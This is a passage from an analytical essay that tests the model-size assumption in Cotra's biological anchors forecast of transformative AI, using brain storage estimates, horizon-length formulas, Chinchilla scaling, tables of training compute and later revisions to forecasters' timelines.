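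That objection is correct about the rate, but a high rate of signals does not necessarily mean that much is stored. A thermostat can send a reading every millisecond for years while its one setting stays the same. Nobody has measured how many bits a person must retain to walk, which is the relevant quantity here.

Vision is the best-studied case of unconscious learning, and Zheng and Meister use it to defend their figure. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, so nearly every edge they saw was within about 20 degrees of vertical, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits, to specify, because the same narrowing applies everywhere in the visual field.

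This argument works for the angles of edges but is much less convincing for everything else people learn by looking. Filling 5e14 bits of synapses in 1e9 seconds would take 500,000 bits a second. The nerve from one eye can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, so the brain would have to retain only half a percent of that. Zheng and Meister accept that such learning is conceivable, but say that nobody has proposed a convincing mechanism for it. Their argument is reasonable, but the behavioural estimates depend on it much more than on the exact number of bits in a typed character.

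Feats of memory are a weaker objection. Zheng and Meister consider an artist who draws a whole city after one helicopter ride. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have memorised 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits a second.

### Whether spare connections help people learn quickly

Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter in training. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, he said that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. To him this suggested that chatbots have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

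The figures above support his premise. Behavioural estimates put a person's lifetime store at 1e9 to 3e10 bits. A trillion parameters at 2 bits each hold 2e12 bits, or about 70 to 2,000 times as much. Spread over the brain's 1e14 synapses, a person's lifetime store would average 0.00001 to 0.0003 bits per synapse.

His conclusion doesn't follow as easily, because the models have also read far more, about 3,000 years' worth of text in GPT-3's case. A brain that has received only a few gigabytes can't hold more than that, however good its learning method. Hinton has made a related point in his lectures, that brains have far more connections than models but much less experience. On that account, backpropagation is good at storing a lot of information in few connections, while the brain's method, whatever it is, is good at learning from few examples.

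Someone who read four words a second without stopping for 1e9 seconds would read 4e9 words and have 25,000 synapses for each of them. A model trained by the Chinchilla rule has one parameter for every 20 training tokens. The brain therefore has roughly half a million times as many synapses per word as the model has parameters per token.

Those spare connections may make fast learning possible. One version of this argument treats learning as a search for a circuit that does the job. A larger network starts with more candidate circuits, so it needs less training to find a good one, but a smaller network can reach the same ability with more training. Landauer similarly speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than it needs for storage. When the computer scientist Lawrence Hunter criticised his estimate, Landauer replied in the title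 of a 1988 paper that it was an estimate of what people remember, "not of underlying cognitive capacities".

If this is right, a model might need far more than 5e9 parameters to learn as people do, even though it could store everything they know in that number. Three considerations limit how much weight the idea can bear:

- In the Chinchilla formula, one part of the error shrinks with size and another with the amount of text. Making the model larger does nothing for the second part, so in present networks size only partly makes up for missing data.
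- The extra synapses may have other uses. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain may need room for inefficient storage, because biological learning rules are limited. However, they find little evidence of duplicate neurons: in the primate retina, each point in view has about one cell of each type.
- Developers can supply the data instead. A model that reads 3,000 years of text does not need to learn from a single lifetime's worth, unless the job requires it to pick up something that nobody has written down.

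The last of these matters most for Cotra's forecast, because storage figures don't show how large a model must be to achieve the human-like learning she required.

### A small core that looks facts up

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, described a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that gives up most of its encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for ability and looks up facts it hasn't stored. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, he guessed that about one billion parameters might eventually be enough. He argued that today's models are so large mainly because they memorise vast amounts of low-quality internet text.

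One billion parameters would hold 2 to 3.6 billion bits, a few times Landauer's estimate for a whole human memory. A core of that size would therefore not necessarily be ignorant by human standards, though it would be by chatbot standards. People also look things up, so it is arguably fairer to compare the core with a person who has a library than with a person taking a memory test.

Nemotron-Cascade 2, which is strong at programming and weaker on knowledge, partly supports Karpathy's view. But it is still 30 times larger than he guessed, and nobody has shown that a one-billion-parameter model can do comparable work. There is also a limit to how much knowledge a core can leave out. A chemist who has to look up what a catalyst is will not think of using one, and a model similarly needs some stored knowledge of what exists before it can search for it.

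Several groups have tried to move facts out of the main network during training, which goes further than giving a finished model a search engine:

- **A database.** Linxi Zhao and colleagues at Cornell trained models in 2025 to send a query to a database whenever a sentence called for a specific fact. The training did not penalise a model for failing to predict the facts it had looked up, so it had little reason to memorise them. The models did about as well as considerably larger ones on tests of factual accuracy, and an editor could correct a fact without retraining.
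- **A bank of extra parameters.** Hadi Pouransari and colleagues at Apple, also in 2025, trained a small model together with a large memory bank, from which it fetches a small block suited to the text at hand. A model of 160 million parameters that fetched 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion performed about as well as an ordinary model of more than twice its size.
- **A lookup table.** In January 2026 DeepSeek researchers described Engram, a table that stores information about short sequences of tokens, such as names and set phrases. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, and the table can sit in ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. A model with the table outperformed a mixture of experts with the same number of parameters and the same training computation, and it gained on reasoning tests as well as on knowledge.

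The facts still take up space in all three designs, but the part that has to run for every token shrinks. Apple's bank is almost 30 times the size of the model that uses it, so together they have more parameters than the ordinary model they matched. Cotra derived her 3e14 from computation, so an external store of any size adds almost nothing to a model's size on her measure, though it could make up nearly all of the total parameter count.

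## What a smaller model does to the training forecast

Cotra put both effects of model size, on the arithmetic per subjective second and on the amount of data, into one formula:

training FLOP = H × F × 1,700 × P^0.8

P is the number of parameters, F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point. The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of data points the model has to learn from. Because the exponent is 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

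Epoch AI describes the horizon as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A language model that predicts the next token needs only one token, a fraction of a second of reading. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by an Epoch AI researcher, contrasts balancing a pole on your hand, where feedback comes within a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. The horizon for running a company could be up to eight orders of magnitude longer, and the formula raises the training compute by the same factor.

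Cotra applied the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game in an hour. With H = 3,600, F = 1e11 and P = 3e9, training takes about 2e25 FLOP. Her report prints 1e11 in place of P, which would give 4e26, but her stated answer comes from the 3e9 parameters she had just assumed.

### Short, medium and long horizons

The three neural network anchors share the same F and P and differ only in H:

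| Anchor | Range of H | Median H | Cotra's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | 20% |

Cotra took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably shaped that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so it might also take months or years to see which of two similar models learns better.

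She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. A model may learn most of what it needs from quick feedback and need only a few long examples. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although she estimated that a typical game lasts about 20 minutes. A simple model of this mix of short and long examples assigns a fixed share of the remaining data to the shortest remaining timescale at each step. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

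*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that nobody can measure horizons well enough to use them in a forecast. It leans towards short horizons, because researchers have so far managed to turn many long tasks into short learning problems. Language models are evidence for this view, since they train mostly by predicting the next token and can now finish tasks that take people hours.

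### How much computation a smaller model saves

A smaller P always reduces the data requirement, but the total saving depends on whether F falls too. Cotra set F at about 30P. If that ratio holds, training computation grows as P × P^0.8 = P^1.8, so making the model ten times smaller cuts training computation by a factor of 63 (1.8 orders of magnitude). If a transformative model has to do as much computation as a brain whatever its size, only the data term shrinks, and the same reduction in size cuts training computation by a factor of 6.3 (0.8 orders of magnitude).

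For a one-second horizon and Cotra's central size, the calculation goes as follows:

1. F = 30 × 3e14 = 9e15 FLOP per subjective second.
2. The model needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 = 6.5e14 data points.
3. Training takes 9e15 × 6.5e14 = 5.8e30 FLOP.

Smaller sizes give much lower totals:

| Parameters | Training FLOP if F = 30P | Training FLOP if F stays at 1e16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3e14 | 6e30 | 6e30 |
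| 1e13 | 1e28 | 4e29 |
| 1e12 | 2e26 | 7e28 |

Going from 3e14 to 1e12 parameters saves a factor of about 29,000 in the middle column and about 100 in the last.

Today's models fall between the two columns. They do far less arithmetic per token than Cotra assumed, but on hard problems they generate so much text that their total arithmetic can come close to that of her brain-scale model, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra's olympiad run. If developers also have to train a model on such long chains of reasoning, they lose part of the saving in arithmetic.

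A longer horizon can cancel the entire saving from a smaller model. A model with 1e12 parameters and the medium anchor's horizon of 8.8 hours needs about 6e30 FLOP to train, the same as a model with 3e14 parameters and a horizon of one second.

### Why the report's medians are lower than the formula

With the short anchor's median horizon of 32 seconds and 3e14 parameters, the formula gives about 2e32 FLOP. Cotra's stated median for that anchor is about 1e31, roughly 20 times lower. She gave every input a probability distribution, including the constant (1,700) and the exponent (0.8), and took the median of the combined result instead of multiplying central values.

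At this size, lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.71 would cut the data requirement about 20-fold. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, wrote that the report's median data requirement was 22 trillion data points, about 30 times fewer than the formula gives at 3e14 parameters. If that is right, the short anchor is 2.2e13 × 1e16 × 32 = 7e30 FLOP, which rounds to the stated median.

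Other accounts of the report differ on the total. Epoch AI's summary puts the centre of the short anchor at 1e32, close to the formula's result. Astral Codex Ten gives H × 1e30 FLOP for a model with 1e15 parameters, 17 times less than the formula. The absolute totals are therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The ratio between the totals for a larger and a smaller model is more reliable, because the constant cancels out.

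### If data grows in proportion to size

Cotra based the exponent of 0.8 largely on the 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies an exponent of 1, so the data term becomes 20P if each token counts as one data point. The two versions give the same data requirement at about 4 billion parameters, and above that size the Chinchilla version requires more data.

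| Parameters | Training FLOP, Cotra's data term | Training FLOP, Chinchilla's data term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3e14 | 6e30 | 5e31 |
| 1e13 | 1e28 | 6e28 |
| 1e12 | 2e26 | 6e26 |

Both columns assume a one-second horizon and F = 30P. A token takes only about a quarter of a second to read, so the last column is probably somewhat too high. Under the new rule, a tenfold cut in size reduces training compute by two orders of magnitude instead of 1.8, or by one instead of 0.8 if F stays at brain level. The new rule's compute estimate is about nine times that of Cotra's formula for a brain-scale model, but only about three times for a trillion-parameter model.

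Chinchilla's effect on the forecast depends on whether the model's size or its ability is held fixed. If a transformative model must have 3e14 parameters, it needs more data than Cotra thought, so it arrives later. If it must reach a certain level of ability, developers can get there more cheaply with a smaller model and more text, so it arrives sooner. The argument that the brain-scale figure is too high depends on the second assumption. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 post supported it by pointing out that an animal cannot easily double its data, because that would take twice the lifespan or much faster neurons. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger than they would need to be if experience were easier to get.

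### The formula and the models developers have trained

In a table compiled around mid-2025, Epoch AI lists estimates of the computation used to train large models. The largest estimate is 4.6e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. The next table compares several known or reported model sizes with the formula, using a one-second horizon and F = 30P. The GPT-3 figure is a common estimate that is not from Epoch AI's list.

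| Model | Parameters | Formula (FLOP) | Estimated actual (FLOP) | Formula ÷ actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 1.75e11 | 9e24 | 3e23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.05e11 | 4e25 | 3.8e25 | 1 |
| GPT-4, total parameters | 1.8e12 (leak) | 6e26 | 2.1e25 | 28 |
| GPT-4, active parameters | 2.46e11 (leak) | 1.6e25 | 2.1e25 | 0.8 |
| Grok-3 | 3e12 (Musk) | 1.5e27 | 4.6e26 | 3 |

The formula is within a factor of 30 for every model, and its large errors are all overestimates. It predicts that a model with about 1.6e12 parameters takes as much computation to train as Grok-3 did, one with 1e13 about 28 times as much, and one with 3e14 about 13,000 times as much.

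The near-perfect match for Llama 3.1 is partly luck, because two errors cancel. The formula gives the model about 3.3 trillion data points. If Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as it did the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the real number was nearly five times as high, and each token took about a fifth of the computation that the formula assumes.

These matches show that Cotra's formula gives sensible costs for models of about a trillion parameters, which developers have already trained. The matches do not show that such a model would be transformative, because the formula only converts a size and a horizon into a cost. The size needed for a transformative model is an assumption that goes into the formula.

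### What the saving means in years

A model that costs less to train becomes affordable sooner, and how much sooner depends on how fast affordable computation grows. According to Epoch AI's account of the report, Cotra expected that after 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Together, these trends amount to about 1.3 doublings a year, or growth of about 2.5 times a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later data showing growth of 10.7 times a year.

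| New size | F | Saving (orders of magnitude) | Years earlier at 2.5 times a year | Years earlier at 10.7 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e13 | stays at 1e16 | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1e13 | 30P | 2.7 | 7 | 3 |
| 1e12 | stays at 1e16 | 2.0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1e12 | 30P | 4.5 | 11 | 4 |

The size assumption matters less when computation grows faster. At Cotra's growth rates, a 300-fold error in model size could move the predicted date by more than a decade. At the measured rates, it moves the date by two to four years. These shifts apply only to the three neural network anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight in her forecast.

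The shifts also overlap with the algorithmic progress that Cotra's forecast already includes. If better data and training let a model with 1e13 parameters do what would have taken 3e14 in 2020, that is a form of algorithmic progress. Threefold gains every year for six years multiply to about 730, which would reduce the 6e30 FLOP for a brain-scale model to about 8e27, close to the 1e28 that the formula gives for 1e13 parameters. Applying both the smaller size and the full algorithmic gain would count some of the same progress twice.

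### How forecasters revised their estimates

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2036. Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of AI research would suffice, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. She expected this to require an appreciably smaller model and a shorter horizon, so model size played a part in her revision, although she did not publish a new parameter count.

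*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to her low estimate of algorithmic progress, not to model size, and traces that estimate largely to one study of image classifiers. She assumed that the computation needed to train a short-horizon model would fall only from about 1e31 to 3e29 FLOP by 2100. At a threefold gain each year, that reduction would take little more than three years. The essay also mentions smaller errors in her forecast of the growth of computation, partly because companies now run training for longer. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

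The essay argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest cancel out and the middle one alone gives nearly the same date. This is persuasive for the date, but it does not test the size assumption, because all three neural network anchors use the same value, 3e14. The essay also argues that METR's time horizons rule out the short anchor. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's H is the length of the feedback loop in training. Models trained mostly on one-token feedback can do hours of work, which is, if anything, evidence for short horizons.

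Astral Codex Ten published a comment from a reader who objected to the essay's account. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 post gives about five reasons for her earlier date, and that none is simply faster algorithmic progress. The two explanations are compatible, because the reader's is about what changed Cotra's mind in 2022 and the essay's is about what the data had shown by 2026.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put inputs he found more plausible into Cotra's spreadsheet and remembers getting a median of about 2030. He thought she had set several values too conservatively: the FLOP per second of a transformative model, the number of medium- and long-horizon data points, and the rate of algorithmic progress. Because Cotra derived P from F, a lower F also implies a smaller model. A critic replied that if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030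 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to suit their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people do tend to do this.

Cotra's own alternative inputs give a similar range of results. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones.

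More recent forecasts can use measurements that did not exist in 2020. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for which Kokotajlo supplied some of the estimates, tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated the speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months. The update puts the speed-up at about 20 times when AI can fully automate coding. If the doubling time stayed at five months, going from 4 to 20 would take a little over a year. The employees probably overestimate their gains, but this method needs no assumption about how large a model must be.

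### Estimates or bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the brain's computation does not determine how much an AI system needs, because that depends on the method, and researchers might find a very different one. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the Astral Codex Ten essay on the subject, he reluctantly placed the right anchor for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Cotra's medians are 1e41 FLOP for evolution and 1e28 FLOP for a childhood. That range of 13 orders of magnitude constrains the estimate very little and includes most of her own distribution.

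*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that methods have not yet changed as drastically as Yudkowsky expected. It still credits him with predicting an earlier date, because he argued that either existing methods would succeed soon or researchers would find better ones. Small models partly support his objection, since training raised SU-01's proof score sixfold without changing its size. But its developers used much more of the same kind of computation, which Cotra's forecast tracks.

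Karnofsky answers this kind of criticism in his essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include every major factor and arrive at a specific temperature. The anchors leave out some factors, such as a breakthrough in algorithm design that would make massive trial and error unnecessary. Epoch AI similarly calls the estimated date for training one big model a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI, because the estimate assumes an unusually brute-force method.

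Success with a smaller model cannot refute 3e14 parameters as an upper bound, but Cotra's forecast was more than a bound. She published a median year and probabilities for particular dates, including about 8% for transformative AI before 2030. In a 2021 interview, she described the date when training becomes affordable as a concrete proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, one for which she could produce a median, and said the real date might be earlier or later. If the proxy were an upper bound, the real date could not be later. She also gave 10% weight to the possibility that every anchor was too low. An input 30 or 300 times too high is therefore an error in the forecast, even if 3e14 parameters is still a valid upper bound.

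### What the lack of a transformation says about size

Models with 1e12 to 1e13 parameters exist, but world economic growth is far below 20 to 30% a year. This counts against the idea that a trillion parameters trained with current methods are enough for transformative AI. Cotra drew a similar inference in 2020. Her raw estimate for the lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that a model trained with about as much computation as AlphaStar would be transformative. AlphaStar was not, so she raised the anchor's median from about 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

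The same reasoning applies to size. As an illustration, suppose someone thinks the required size is equally likely to be anywhere from 1e11 to 1e15 parameters on a logarithmic scale, which gives a median of 1e13. Models have now reached about 3e12 parameters without transforming the economy. If that ruled out every smaller size, the median would rise to about 5.5e13. If it only halved the probability of those sizes, the median would rise to about 2.3e13. Both are well below 3e14, the centre of Cotra's distribution. The evidence changes little for someone who starts from that distribution, because it already gave such small models a low chance of being large enough.

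Halving is probably nearer the mark than ruling the sizes out, for three reasons:

- **Time.** No published model exceeded 1.8e12 parameters until July 2026. Cotra's definition assumes that people use a model wherever it would be profitable, and businesses cannot reorganise around a new model in a few months.
- **Training.** A model's failure may come from too short a horizon or the wrong kind of data. In 2020 Cotra gave two possible explanations for why models had not yet learned to pick up complex new skills quickly: they were too small, or their horizons were too short. The economic record cannot separate the two.
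- **The bar.** Under Cotra's 2022 criterion, the first thing to look for is much faster AI research, which would appear inside AI companies before it appeared in growth statistics. The redacted METR study that suggests AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is weak evidence that this has begun.

The record contains little about models with more than 3e12 parameters. Li's central estimates for the largest closed models are between 3.5e12 and 5.3e12, and his ranges extend past 1e13. No developer has confirmed a released model of that size, so the absence of a transformation so far is weak evidence about whether 1e13 parameters would be enough.
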